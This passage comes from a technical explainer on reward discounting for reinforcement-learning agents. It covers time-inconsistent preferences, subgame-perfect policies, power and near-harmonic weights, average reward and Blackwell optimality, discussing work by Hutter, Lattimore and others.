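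Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such policy exists for every discount matrix and every environment in their framework, provided that observations, like actions, come from a finite set. Their proof goes through a series of finite problems:

1. Change the environment so that it pays nothing after step $T$. The game now has a last step that matters, so backward induction finds a subgame-perfect policy for it. Do this for $T = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, which gives an endless list of policies.
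2. There are only finitely many possible actions at step 1, so infinitely many policies on the list must agree there. Among those, infinitely many also agree on what to do at step 2 after each history, and so on. Following this through leads to one limiting policy that agrees with some policies on the list for as many steps as we like.
3. Suppose that a player could gain by departing from the limiting policy. Because the framework requires obtainable value to fade to zero, rewards in the distant future hardly affect that player's total, so for a large enough $T$ it could also gain by departing from one of the policies on the list. That is impossible, since those policies are subgame-perfect for their own finite problems.

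If the weights are time consistent, all the players rank the policies the same way, and any best policy is also subgame-perfect. Otherwise, a subgame-perfect policy may differ from anything an ordinary reward maximiser would do. Lattimore and Hutter show this by changing the example above so that chance first sends the agent into one of two versions of the game. In one version, the agent can still take the reward of 3 at step 2. In the other, that option gives a reward of only 1, so the later player prefers to wait.

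Both versions offer the reward sequences 4, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 3. The foreseeing agent takes the 4 in the first version but continues in the second, where it can rely on its later self. An agent with a single list of weights ranks the two sequences the same way in both versions, so it can't prefer the first sequence in one and the second in the other. A designer therefore can't always replace a foreseeing agent with a time-consistent one that behaves identically.

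### More than one equilibrium

In the growing offer, a naive agent with a window of two waits forever. If the agent foresees its own change of mind, it has exactly two subgame-perfect policies, which are to accept at every odd step or to accept at every even step.

To see why, suppose the policy is to accept at odd steps. At step 2, the agent knows it will accept at step 3, which is inside its window and gives a larger reward, so it waits. At step 1, it knows it will wait at step 2, and step 3 is outside its window, so it has nothing to gain by waiting and accepts. No other pattern works. If the policy were to accept at two steps in a row, the agent at the first step would prefer to wait for the larger reward. If the policy were to wait at two steps in a row, the agent at the first step would get no reward within its window by waiting, so it would accept.

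Accepting at odd steps earns 1/2 at step 1, while accepting at even steps earns 2/3 at step 2. By the same reasoning, a window of $H$ steps gives $H$ subgame-perfect policies, each accepting at every $H$-th step. With a window of 10, the payoff ranges from 1/2 to 10/11, depending on which policy the agent follows.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player could choose between the policies, since it moves first, and that it would do best to wait and get 2/3 at step 2. But the same reasoning applies to the second player, which moves first in the rest of the game and would rather wait for 3/4 at step 3. If every player chooses its preferred policy this way, the foreseeing agent never accepts and ends up like the naive one. To avoid this, the players need a way to settle on one policy and keep to it, which subgame perfection alone doesn't provide.

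In their journal paper, Lattimore and Hutter list the choice between such policies as an open question and call it surprisingly understudied. They see the difficulty of choosing as another reason to use time-consistent weights. The problem also arises outside artificial examples. Krusell and Smith put quasi-hyperbolic weights into a standard model of economic growth and, according to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, found a continuum of equilibria.

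### Discount factors that change with age

The existence theorem doesn't tell an agent how to find a subgame-perfect policy. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, study this problem for Markov decision processes, environments in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. At each step, their agent uses geometric weights, but the factor depends on its age. If $g(k)$ is the factor at decision $k$, the weights are

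$$d^k_t = g(k)^{\,t-k}$$

A hyperbolic agent uses the same list of weights at every decision, and the discount factor changes along the list. Here the factor is constant along each list but changes from one decision to the next, which can produce the same kind of reversal. In the paper's example, the agent can have 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At step 0 its factor is 0.95, and the rewards are worth 85.7 and 89.6, so it plans to wait for the 110. At step 1 its factor has dropped to 0.75, and they are worth 56.3 and 46.4, so it prefers the 100.

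An agent that foresees its own change of mind looks for a compromise with its later selves, which can lead to an action that none of them would choose alone. Gan and colleagues give an example in which the discount factor is 0.1 at the first step and 0.8 from then on. An agent with a constant factor of 0.1 would stay where it is, and one with a constant factor of 0.8 would move to a second state. Under the subgame-perfect policy, the agent moves to a third state instead, because its impatient first self knows that its patient later selves would use the next step to move to a state that gives no reward at first.

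Their existence proof also shows how to construct a policy if the discount factor converges to a limit. In a finite environment, the best policy for a constant factor changes only at finitely many values of that factor. If the limit isn't one of those values, after some date $T$ the factor stays in a range where the best policy never changes, and all the players from $T$ onward can use that policy. The agent then works back from $T$ to its first decision by backward induction.

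The calculation can still be very long. Gan and colleagues prove that computing even the first action is EXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve in exponential time. This holds when the factor stays constant up to a date $T$ and is zero afterwards. Much of the difficulty arises because a distant date can be written in few digits. If $T$ is a 30-digit number, it is short to write, but an agent that works back through $T$ steps would never finish. The difficulty disappears if $T$ is a fixed constant.

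An approximate policy, in which each player may lose up to a small amount $\varepsilon$, exists whenever the factor has a limit, including the limits that the exact construction excludes. The time needed to find one depends on how quickly the factor approaches its limit. Ignoring the distant future would be enough for an ordinary agent but isn't enough here, because each player's result depends on what the next players do, and their results depend on the players after them, without end.

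More recent work looks for ways to compute or learn these policies. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) studies when equilibria exist and how to reach them by repeatedly improving a policy. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) covers agents that learn by trial and error in continuous time. It describes progress there as very limited, since almost all existing continuous-time methods assume time-consistent preferences.

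## Power weights: a horizon that grows with age

Quadratic weights give the reward at step $t$ the same weight at every decision:

$$d^k_t = \frac{1}{t(t+1)}$$

Power weights are the age-indexed weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on from the first section. An agent that uses them looks further ahead as it ages but still keeps to its plans. Hutter recommends them because the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale in advance.

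Each weight equals $1/t - 1/(t+1)$, so when we add up the weights from step $k$ onward, everything cancels except the first term:

$$\Gamma_k = \Big(\frac{1}{k}-\frac{1}{k+1}\Big) + \Big(\frac{1}{k+1}-\frac{1}{k+2}\Big) + \cdots = \frac{1}{k}$$

At age $k$, half of the remaining weight on future rewards falls within the next $k$ steps, so the half-weight horizon equals the agent's age. The horizon that holds 95% of the weight is 19 times the agent's age.

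Power weights have the more general form $t^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ must be greater than 1 for the sum of the weights to be finite. If we write $\beta = 1+\varepsilon$ and approximate the sum by an integral, the total weight remaining at decision $k$ is about $k^{-\varepsilon}/\varepsilon$. Half of it is left after $h$ more decisions, where $(k+h)/k = 2^{1/\varepsilon}$.

Near-harmonic weights, $1/(t \ln^2 t)$, fall more slowly than any of these but still have a finite sum. They start at step 2 because $\ln 1$ is zero. The weight remaining from step $k$ on is about $1/\ln k$. It halves after $h$ more steps, when $\ln(k+h) = 2\ln k$, so $k+h = k^2$.

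The table, adapted from Hutter, compares these weights with two earlier families. The quasi-horizon, as before, is $\Gamma_k/d^k_k$.

| | Weight on $r_t$ | Weight remaining at decision $k$ | Half-weight horizon | Quasi-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to step $m$, then 0 | $m-k+1$ | $(m-k+1)/2$ | $m-k+1$ |
| Geometric | $\gamma^t$ | $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$ | $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$ | $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
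| Quadratic | $1/(t(t+1))$ | $1/k$ | $k$ | $k+1$ |
| Power | $t^{-1-\varepsilon}$ | about $k^{-\varepsilon}/\varepsilon$ | about $(2^{1/\varepsilon}-1)\,k$ | about $k/\varepsilon$ |
| Near-harmonic | $1/(t\ln^2 t)$ | about $1/\ln k$ | about $k^2$ | about $k\ln k$ |

With power weights, the horizon is a fixed multiple of the agent's age, but that multiple is very sensitive to the exponent. An exponent of 3 gives a multiple of about 0.4, 1.5 gives 3, and 1.1 gives 1,023. An exponent of 1.01 gives about $10^{30}$, although the quasi-horizon is then only about 100 times the agent's age. The two measures differ because the weights far in the future are tiny but there are very many of them.

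### Dates instead of delays

At decision 1, the power weights $1, 1/2^\beta, 1/3^\beta, \ldots$ are identical to hyperbolic weights with $\kappa = 1$ and exponent $\beta$, so the two agents make the same first plan. At decision 2, the hyperbolic agent starts the list again from 1, whereas the power agent drops the first entry and continues with the rest. Since the power agent uses one list for its whole life, it is time consistent by the characterisation theorem.

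To compare the two agents at later ages, we can divide the power weights at decision $k$ by the weight on the immediate reward:

$$\frac{t^{-\beta}}{k^{-\beta}} = \frac{1}{\big(1+\frac{1}{k}(t-k)\big)^{\beta}}$$

This is a hyperbolic weight with $\kappa = 1/k$. At decision 100, the power agent is as patient as a hyperbolic agent with $\kappa = 0.01$. In effect, its $\kappa$ keeps falling at exactly the rate that preserves its earlier plans.

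The agent in the previous section that learned about a constant risk of death from its own survival had the same declining $\kappa$, if it started at 1. Its weights have exponent 1, so they aren't summable. If its initial beliefs about the hazard rate follow a gamma distribution with shape $\beta$ instead of an exponential one, the same calculation gives weights $t^{-\beta}$. Power weights therefore suit an agent that cares equally about every reward it lives to receive and faces a constant risk of unknown size.

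The choice between 100 on one day and 110 on the next shows how the two kinds of weights differ. With quadratic weights, a reward at step $t+1$ has $t/(t+2)$ times the weight of a reward at step $t$, and this ratio exceeds 10/11 when $t$ is greater than 20. The agent therefore prefers the 110 if the 100 is due after step 20 and the 100 if it is due before then, no matter when it makes the comparison.

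On day 1, this agent prefers 100 today to 110 tomorrow, but prefers 110 on day 32 to 100 on day 31. A hyperbolic agent with $\kappa = 1$ has the same two preferences. The agents differ only when day 31 arrives, when the hyperbolic agent takes the 100 and the quadratic agent still waits for the 110. Similarly, someone who makes both of the previous section's choices between \$20 and \$50 in a single sitting might have either kind of weights. To find out whether that person is time inconsistent, an experimenter would have to wait three years and ask again.

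### The growing offer at two ages

With quadratic weights, accepting the original growing offer at step $n$ is worth

$$\frac{1}{n(n+1)}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{(n+1)^2}$$

This is 1/4 at step 1 and 1/9 at step 2, so the agent accepts immediately and gets 1/2.

Now suppose the same agent meets a new growing offer at step 100. The first offer pays 1/2 at step 100, the second pays 2/3 at step 101, and the $j$-th pays $j/(j+1)$ at step $99+j$. The table gives the value of each offer, with the weights rescaled so that the reward at step 100 has weight 1.

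| Offer | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.875 | 0.889 |
| Weight | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.961 | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.907 | 0.890 | 0.874 |
| Value | 0.500 | 0.654 | 0.721 | 0.754 | 0.771 | 0.778 | **0.779** | 0.777 |

The agent waits for the seventh offer, at step 106, and gets 7/8. A geometric agent with $\gamma = 0.98$ would also wait for the seventh offer, but it would do so at every age.

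For a fresh offer that opens at step $k$, the next offer is better than the $j$-th when

$$\frac{j+1}{(j+2)(k+j)(k+j+1)} > \frac{j}{(j+1)(k+j-1)(k+j)}$$

which simplifies to $2j^2+3j < k-1$. At step 10 the agent waits for the second offer, at step 1,000 for the 22nd, and at step 10,000 for the 70th. The waiting time grows roughly with the square root of half the agent's age, much more slowly than the horizon, because each further offer improves the payoff by less.

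Age alone doesn't make the agent wait. If the original offer were still open at step 100, the agent would accept it immediately, because waiting one more step would raise the payoff by about 0.01% and lower the weight by about 2%.

A long horizon doesn't guarantee patience over the next step either. With an exponent of 1.01, half the total weight at decision 1 lies beyond about $10^{30}$ steps. But the reward at step 2 has only about half the weight of the reward at step 1, so this agent also accepts the first offer.

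### The case for a growing horizon

The main advantage of power weights is that no task is permanently beyond the agent's horizon. In the earlier choice between 0.01 now and 1 after 5,000 steps, a geometric agent with $\gamma = 0.999$ always takes the 0.01. A quadratic agent also takes the 0.01 when it is young, but from decision 556 onward it waits for the larger reward.

The quadratic agent also becomes more patient without changing its objective. At step $k$, it weights the next reward at $k/(k+2)$ of the immediate one, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9 at step 18, 0.99 at step 198 and 0.999 at step 1,998. At step 18, it already weights the reward at step 199 at 0.99 of the reward at step 198, so its plans account for how patient it will be by then. In the model of Gan and colleagues, by contrast, every change of discount factor gives the agent a new objective.

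Power weights also depend less on how long a step lasts. With quadratic weights, the horizon in seconds equals the agent's age in seconds, however often it acts, so the designer doesn't have to adjust the weights for step length, as they would have to adjust $\gamma$.

Lattimore and Hutter find power weights attractive because they are time consistent without committing the agent to a fixed horizon. They also mention that these weights lead to good long-run learning, which a later section covers. They see power weights as a reason to generalise Samuelson's sliding model, which the weights don't fit.

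Hutter adds that people aged $k$ years seem to plan for perhaps the next $k$ years at most. This casual observation is more convincing for a ten-year-old than for an eighty-year-old, whose horizon is probably shrinking. An artificial agent with no expected lifespan doesn't have a shrinking horizon for that reason, but this difference also makes the comparison with people a weak argument for giving the agent power weights.

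### The case against

Under quadratic weights, a young agent is very short-sighted. At decision 1, half the weight is on the immediate reward and half is on all later rewards. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 0.9 at every later step. The first option is worth 0.5 and the second 0.45, so it takes the first. If it faced the same choice at decision 2, it would take the second, because the first would be worth 0.167 and the second 0.3.

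Time consistency doesn't prevent this mistake, because the agent never departs from its plan. The mistake matters most where harm is irreversible, and Hutter's example of such harm is the loss of an arm. A smaller exponent helps in this case. With an exponent of 1.01, the immediate reward at decision 1 has only about 1% of the weight, so the agent would choose the reward of 0.9 per step.

The agent's behaviour also depends on when its clock starts. If the designer starts the clock at 100 instead of 1, the agent's first growing offer earns it 7/8 instead of 1/2, and it avoids the mistake just described. But this sets a horizon of 100 steps for the first decision, which brings back the arbitrary time scale that power weights were supposed to remove. The choice matters less as the agent ages. After a million steps, a head start of 99 changes the horizon by about 0.01%, whereas the choice of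 $\gamma$ affects a geometric agent just as much at every age.

Resetting the agent's clock during its life makes the agent inconsistent. Suppose the agent is waiting for the seventh offer, which comes at step 106, and an operator restarts it at step 103 with its clock back at 1. The agent then accepts the fourth offer immediately, for 4/5. If the operator reset the clock before every decision, the agent would have sliding weights, and with $t^{-\beta}$ these would be exactly the hyperbolic weights with $\kappa = 1$. An engineer who copies or restarts a power agent therefore has to preserve its age as well as its memory.

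Planning is also harder when the weights depend on the agent's age. The agent can't always reuse a solution when it returns to the same state, and it has to search further ahead as it gets older.

### Three families in one simulation

Lamont and colleagues also tested power weights in their environment, a short chain of states with a small reward of 4 and a large one of 1,000. Taking the small reward sends the agent back to the start, and always taking the long route brings the large reward every six steps. The agent was AIμ, a version of AIXI that already knows its environment.

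Their planner, ρUCT, is a form of Monte-Carlo tree search. It simulates many possible futures and records the average weighted reward that follows each action. It uses these averages to decide which futures to simulate next. At each simulated decision, it tries the action $a$ with the highest score

$$\frac{\hat V(a)}{m\,\rho} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_a}}$$

Here $\hat V(a)$ is the average for action $a$ so far, $m$ is the number of steps searched, and $\rho$ is the gap between the largest and smallest possible reward. $N$ is the number of visits to this decision, and $N_a$ is the number of those visits in which the search tried $a$. The last term is a bonus for rarely tried actions, and the exploration constant $C$ scales it.

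| | Geometric | Hyperbolic | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights tested | $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 1.0 | $\kappa$ from 1.0 to 3.0 | exponent 1.01 |
| Steps searched | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Simulated futures | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Exploration constant | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Total reward over 200 steps | 792 or 33,000 | 792 or 33,000 | 15,412 |
| Inconsistent actions | 0 | 200 at $\kappa = 1.8$, otherwise 0 | 0 |

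Unlike the geometric and hyperbolic agents, the power agent changed its behaviour with age. For about 100 steps it took only the small reward. It then began to alternate between collecting a large reward and taking the small one for a few steps. These periods on the small reward became shorter until the agent took only the long route. Its total of 15,412 must have come from 15 large rewards and 103 small ones, since no other combination fits into 200 steps.

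The published accounts of the hyperbolic runs contradict each other. The full paper describes the agent as patient when $\kappa$ was above 1.8, but Lamont and colleagues describe it in their conference abstract as patient when $\kappa$ was below 1.8. The abstract is probably right because it fits the formula. If so, the odd result from the previous section is just a misprint.

Lamont and colleagues tested only one exponent and expected other exponents to change only the length and timing of the stages. The totals don't show which family is best. A geometric agent with $\gamma = 0.6$ earned more than twice as much as the power agent, but one with $\gamma = 0.4$ earned about a twentieth as much. The planner settings also differed between the families.

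### How much was due to the planner

On their conference poster, Lamont and colleagues write that the growing horizon directly caused the power agent's switch at around step 100. They had chosen a known environment without randomness so that any change in behaviour would come from the weights. But the planner is another possible cause, and the published numbers suggest that it was an important one.

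At step 1, with an exponent of 1.01, a reward of 1,000 on the sixth step is worth about 164, while taking the small reward on all seven steps of the search is worth about 10. An agent that planned exactly would therefore take the long route from the start. The exponent would have to be about 100 for the weights alone to keep the agent on the small reward for 100 steps. An exact planner should also switch once and not switch back, since the weights only become flatter, so the alternation looks like noise in the search.

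The hyperbolic result has a similar problem. At $\kappa = 1.8$, starting on the long route immediately is worth about 100, and taking one small reward first is worth about 89. An exact planner would begin to procrastinate only when $\kappa$ reached about 8. The geometric runs fit better, because an exact planner would switch routes at a $\gamma$ close to 0.4.

The long route is hard for this kind of search to find, because it looks worse than the small reward until a simulated future happens to reach the end of the route. Aslanides had already found that, in one of his grid environments, AIμ never found the reward when it could simulate only a few futures, even though it knew the environment.

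The size of the weights may explain why the power agent's search improved with age. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change how much the rewards count relative to the planner's exploration bonus, which isn't scaled with them. By step 100, the weight on the immediate reward has fallen from 1 to about 0.01. The bonus then counts about 100 times as much relative to the rewards, so the planner tries unpromising actions more often and is more likely to find the long route. This could make the agent seem more patient even if the ratios between its weights never changed.

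Lamont and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. For power weights, they lowered the exploration constant and increased the number of simulated futures, because a large exploration bonus would outweigh the shrinking weights and make the agent erratic. Because they ran more simulations, they cut the search to the minimum of seven steps. Another remedy is to rescale the weights at every decision so that the immediate reward always has weight 1. This would not change the agent's objective, so repeating the run with rescaled weights would show how much of the switch came from the growing horizon.

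No known study replicates the experiment. Fedus and colleagues ran larger deep-learning experiments, but mainly on hyperbolic weights. In *Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning*, Ali writes that the whole area seems understudied and that most research still uses geometric weights.

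## No discounting and average reward

An agent that doesn't discount gives every future reward the same weight at every decision:

$$d^k_t = 1 \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

These are geometric weights with $\gamma = 1$, so they are time consistent, but no finite number of steps holds half the weight.

An agent that sums rewards without discounting can't prefer earning 1 at every step to earning 0.1 at every step, because both totals are infinite. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* lists conditions that together guarantee a best policy in every environment: bounded rewards, finitely many actions and percepts, and summable weights. The undiscounted agent fails the last condition because it weights every step equally, so its weights have no finite sum.

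In the growing-offer example, the total reward is always finite, but no policy is best, because accepting one date later always gives a higher total and never accepting gives 0.

The agent could settle for a nearly optimal policy. Accepting at any step from 99 onward comes within 0.01 of the limiting payoff of 1. But if the agent reconsiders at every step, waiting one more step also keeps it within 0.01 of the limit, so this tolerance never makes it accept. It would need a further rule, such as accepting at the first step that is good enough.

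### Ever longer lifetimes

One way to avoid infinite sums is to find the best policy for a fixed lifetime $m$ and then let $m$ grow. In the growing offer, an agent with a fixed lifetime waits until its last step to accept. At any given step, every agent with a long enough lifetime is therefore still waiting, so the limiting agent never accepts and gets nothing.

Hutter sums this up as "Immortal agents are lazy". His original example, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, is an agent that earns $s^2$ days of holiday by working for $s$ days in a row. A day of holiday gives a reward of 1 and a day of work gives 0. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is 10 days of work and then 100 days of holiday. With 10,100 days, it is 100 days of work and 10,000 of holiday. In general, the best total is

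$$m + \tfrac{1}{2} - \sqrt{m + \tfrac{1}{4}}$$

which is nearly the whole lifetime. But as $m$ grows, the holiday starts later and later, and the limiting agent works forever for a total reward of 0. ("Lazy" fits the growing offer better than it fits this agent.)

An immortal agent could do very well in this environment by working one day and taking one off, then working two and taking four off, then working three and taking nine off, and so on. After ten rounds it has had 385 holidays in 440 days, and the share of holidays tends to 1. Good policies therefore exist, and the failure comes from taking the limit of the finite plans.

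A more careful definition of the limit doesn't solve the problem. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, an early account of AIXI, defines a limit that always exists if the agent has finitely many actions. In effect, this limit keeps the actions that are best for arbitrarily long lifetimes, and in the growing offer the only such action is to wait.

### Moving the weights into the environment

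In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. To define this measure, they had to decide how much early success should count relative to later success.

Their longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), gives an example with two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step. The other explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 per step on average, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps their totals are 90 and 36, and the second agent overtakes the first only after step 640. A geometric discount factor would determine which agent is better, but each factor would give a different measure of intelligence, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure.

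Their solution leaves it to the environment both to keep the total finite and to express a preference about timing. They drop the weights and admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so that the value of a policy is

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\Big] \le 1$$

Any environment with rewards between 0 and 1 can be adapted so that its total reward is bounded, for example by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $2^{-t}$. This has the same effect as geometric discounting with $\gamma = 1/2$. Another environment might give no reward for 1,000 steps and then a reward of 1, which favors patience. How far ahead the agent needs to look therefore depends on the environment.

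One objection is that nothing requires the universe to cap an agent's total reward. Legg and Hutter reply that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, not something the universe gives out. Strictly, they say, it should come from a separate goal system, which a designer can cap, but they treat this system as part of the environment for simplicity. This answers the objection, but someone still has to decide how to spread the limited total over time. *Universal Intelligence* suggests geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to enforce the cap.

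Lattimore and Hutter call the approach elegant. It needs no discount matrix and allows much more complex preferences about timing than a matrix can express. For example, the environment can reward early consumption after some histories and late consumption after others. The environment can also represent the risk that comes with delay. But whoever controls the agent can no longer directly adjust how myopic it is. The approach also rules out environments whose rewards don't eventually fade, such as one that gives a reward of 1 for every step a machine keeps running. A designer could include that environment only by rescaling its rewards, which amounts to choosing weights.

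The cap doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists either, because it admits the growing offer, whose total reward never exceeds 1. The lack of a best policy is harmless for a measure of intelligence, which requires only the value of a given agent, but it matters for an agent trying to maximise that value.

The requirement that obtainable value fade to zero is meant to guarantee that a best policy exists. Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 paper applies it only to the expected value still to come under each policy, which is too weak. In the growing offer, a policy either collects the reward at some date, after which nothing is left, or never collects anything, so the condition holds for every policy. The condition should instead require that the most any policy could still obtain fades to zero. The growing offer does not meet this stronger condition, because an agent that has waited a million steps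 can still get almost 1.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) points out that there is also no way of knowing whether an arbitrary program will respect the cap. With geometric weights, a tester can stop a trial once the remaining rewards hardly count, which is after 90 steps for $\gamma = 0.95$ and a tolerance of 1%. But these weights are smallest for the later steps, when the agent has learned the most. The paper therefore uses undiscounted rewards over trials of fixed length. More theoretical work still follows Legg and Hutter, including *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023), which leaves any discounting to the environments.

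### Average reward

Another option is to compare policies by their reward per step. The average over the first $m$ steps is

$$U_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t$$

and the average reward is the limit of $U_m$ as $m$ grows, if the limit exists. For a fixed $m$, maximising the average is the same as maximising the total over a lifetime of $m$ steps. Taking the limit for each policy separately, and only then comparing policies, avoids the problem with the holiday example. The agent that works for longer and longer stretches and takes the holidays it has earned has an average reward of 1, and the agent that works forever has an average of 0.

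Under average reward, 1 per step also ranks above 0.1 per step, and the agent that explores for 80 steps ranks above the one that earns 0.9. However, the rewards in any finite stretch of time have no effect on the average. An agent that wastes its first million steps has the same average reward as one that does well from the start, provided they do equally well afterwards.

In the growing offer, this makes the agent indifferent between all policies. A single reward of at most 1 adds nothing to an average over infinite time, so every policy has an average reward of 0. Best policies now exist, but they include never accepting the offer.

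The limit may also fail to exist. Hutter gives the example of a reward sequence made of runs that double in length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. The average is 1/3 after 3 steps, 5/7 after 7, 1/3 again after 15 and 21/31 after 31. It keeps swinging between 1/3 and about 2/3 forever, because each run is longer than all the earlier runs combined.

### When average and discounted value agree

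Hutter compared the average with the discounted value that an agent sees as it grows old. Let $d_t$ be age-indexed, summable weights that never increase, and let $V_k$ be the normalised value of the rewards from step $k$ onward:

$$V_k = \frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\sum_{t=k}^{\infty} d_t\, r_t$$

Take the alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Its average reward is 1/2. With geometric weights, the value from a step that pays 1 is

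$$(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\cdots) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{1}{1+\gamma}$$

and the value from a step that pays 0 is $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ these are 0.526 and 0.474. The value alternates between them forever, so it has no limit, because the agent's horizon never grows to cover more of the sequence.

With quadratic weights, the value starts at 0.693 and then falls to 0.386, but by decision 100 it is within 0.003 of 1/2. The horizon grows with the agent's age, so the agent averages over more and more rewards.

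In the sequence with doubling runs, the value doesn't converge even with quadratic weights. The weight remaining at step $k$ is $1/k$, so a run that begins at step $k$ and lasts $k$ steps has half of that weight, the next run has a quarter, and so on. The value is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3 at the start of a run of 1s and 1/3 at the start of a run of 0s.

With the near-harmonic weights $1/(t\ln^2 t)$, the value does settle, tending to 1/2. The weight remaining at step $2^j$ is roughly proportional to $1/j$, so the weights decline across whole runs much as quadratic weights decline across single steps. The agent therefore averages over more and more runs.

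| | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | Doubling runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1/2 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.9$ | swings between 0.474 and 0.526 | swings between 0 and 1 |
| Quadratic | 1/2 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Wherever both the average and the discounted value settle, they settle on the same number. Hutter proves that this is true for every bounded reward sequence and all summable weights that never increase. He also shows when one limit guarantees the other, using the quasi-horizon $\Gamma_k/d_k$:

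- If the quasi-horizon grows in proportion to age or faster, then whenever the average has a limit, so does the discounted value.
- If the quasi-horizon grows in proportion to age or more slowly, then whenever the discounted value has a limit, so does the average.

Power weights satisfy both conditions, so with these weights, if either limit exists, the other does too. Geometric weights satisfy only the second condition, and near-harmonic weights only the first. Neither condition can be weakened, because for any non-increasing weights that violate one of them, Hutter constructs a reward sequence for which the guarantee fails.

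The proof of the first result rebuilds the discounted value from averages. Since the weights never increase, we can write each one as a sum of the drops that come after it, $d_t = \delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \cdots$, where $\delta_j = d_j - d_{j+1}$. The discounted sum from step $k$ is then a weighted sum of plain totals, with the total from step $k$ to step $j$ weighted by $\delta_j$. Each of these totals equals $jU_j - (k-1)U_{k-1}$. If all the averages involved are within $\varepsilon$ of a limit $\alpha$, it follows that

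$$|V_k - \alpha| \le \Big(1 + \frac{2k\,d_k}{\Gamma_k}\Big)\,\varepsilon$$

The fraction is twice the agent's age divided by its quasi-horizon. For quadratic weights it is always below 2, so the error is at most $3\varepsilon$. For geometric weights with $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction is 20 at age 1,000 and 20,000 at age one million, so the bound becomes useless.

The weights must not increase, or they could favor unusual rewards. In the alternating sequence, an agent that weighted only the even steps would always get a value of 0, although the average reward is 1/2.

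These theorems compare two ways of valuing the same reward sequence. They don't imply that an agent maximising one value will also maximise the other, since agents maximising different values may choose different sequences.

### Blackwell optimality

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) shows the difference with a simple environment. The agent has a choice in only one state. Going left gives an immediate reward of 1, and going right gives a reward of 2 on the fifth step. If both routes return to the starting state after five steps, the left route earns 0.2 per step and the right route earns 0.4. But a geometric agent compares 1 with $2\gamma^4$, so it goes left forever if $\gamma$ is below 0.841.

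The agent goes right for every $\gamma$ above that threshold, so going right is Blackwell optimal (named after the mathematician David Blackwell). A policy is Blackwell optimal if, for some critical factor $\gamma^* < 1$, it is best in every state for every $\gamma$ from $\gamma^*$ up to 1.

Every finite Markov decision process has such a policy. There are finitely many ways to assign one action to each state, and the value of each assignment is a ratio of polynomials in $\gamma$. Any two of these values are either always equal or cross only finitely many times, so the ranking of the assignments stops changing once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

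A Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises average reward, but the reverse isn't always true. Suppose an agent can collect a one-off bonus of 100 before starting a routine that gives a reward of 1 per step. Its long-run average reward is 1 whether or not it collects the bonus, but only collecting it is Blackwell optimal. Blackwell optimality therefore distinguishes between some policies that have the same average reward.

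In the growing offer, no policy is Blackwell optimal, because the date at which a geometric agent accepts moves later without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The proof that one exists doesn't apply here, since the payoff depends on the date and so the environment has infinitely many states. The limit of the geometric agent's policies is never to accept, just as with ever longer lifetimes.

Even when a Blackwell-optimal policy exists, the critical factor depends on the environment, so choosing $\gamma$ for an unknown environment remains a problem. If the two routes took 500 steps instead of five, with the reward of 2 on the last step, the critical factor would rise from 0.841 to 0.9986. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a similar example with a critical factor of about 0.803, and cites a proof by Schwartz that discounting can choose the wrong policy for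 $\gamma$ arbitrarily close to 1.

### Is discounting an objective or a method?

Naik and colleagues argue that discounting shouldn't define the objective in tasks that never end. They start from the usual definition of an optimal policy, which is one whose discounted value in every state is at least as high as that of any other policy. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate action for each state. But large problems need function approximation, in which a compact representation such as a neural network covers many states at once and can't express every policy. Among the policies it can express, there may be none that is best in every state.

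For example, suppose an agent spends long periods in a red room and a blue room, and its policy must use the same action in both. Going left gives a reward of 1 in the red room and 0 in the blue room, and going right does the opposite. "Always left" has the higher discounted value from the red room, and "always right" has the higher value from the blue room, so the definition doesn't rank the two policies. Average reward does rank them. If the agent spends 70% of its time in the red room, "always left" averages 0.7 per step and "always right" averages 0.3.

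One might repair the discounted objective by averaging the values of all states. Naik and colleagues show that if each state counts in proportion to the time the policy spends there, the result is the average reward again:

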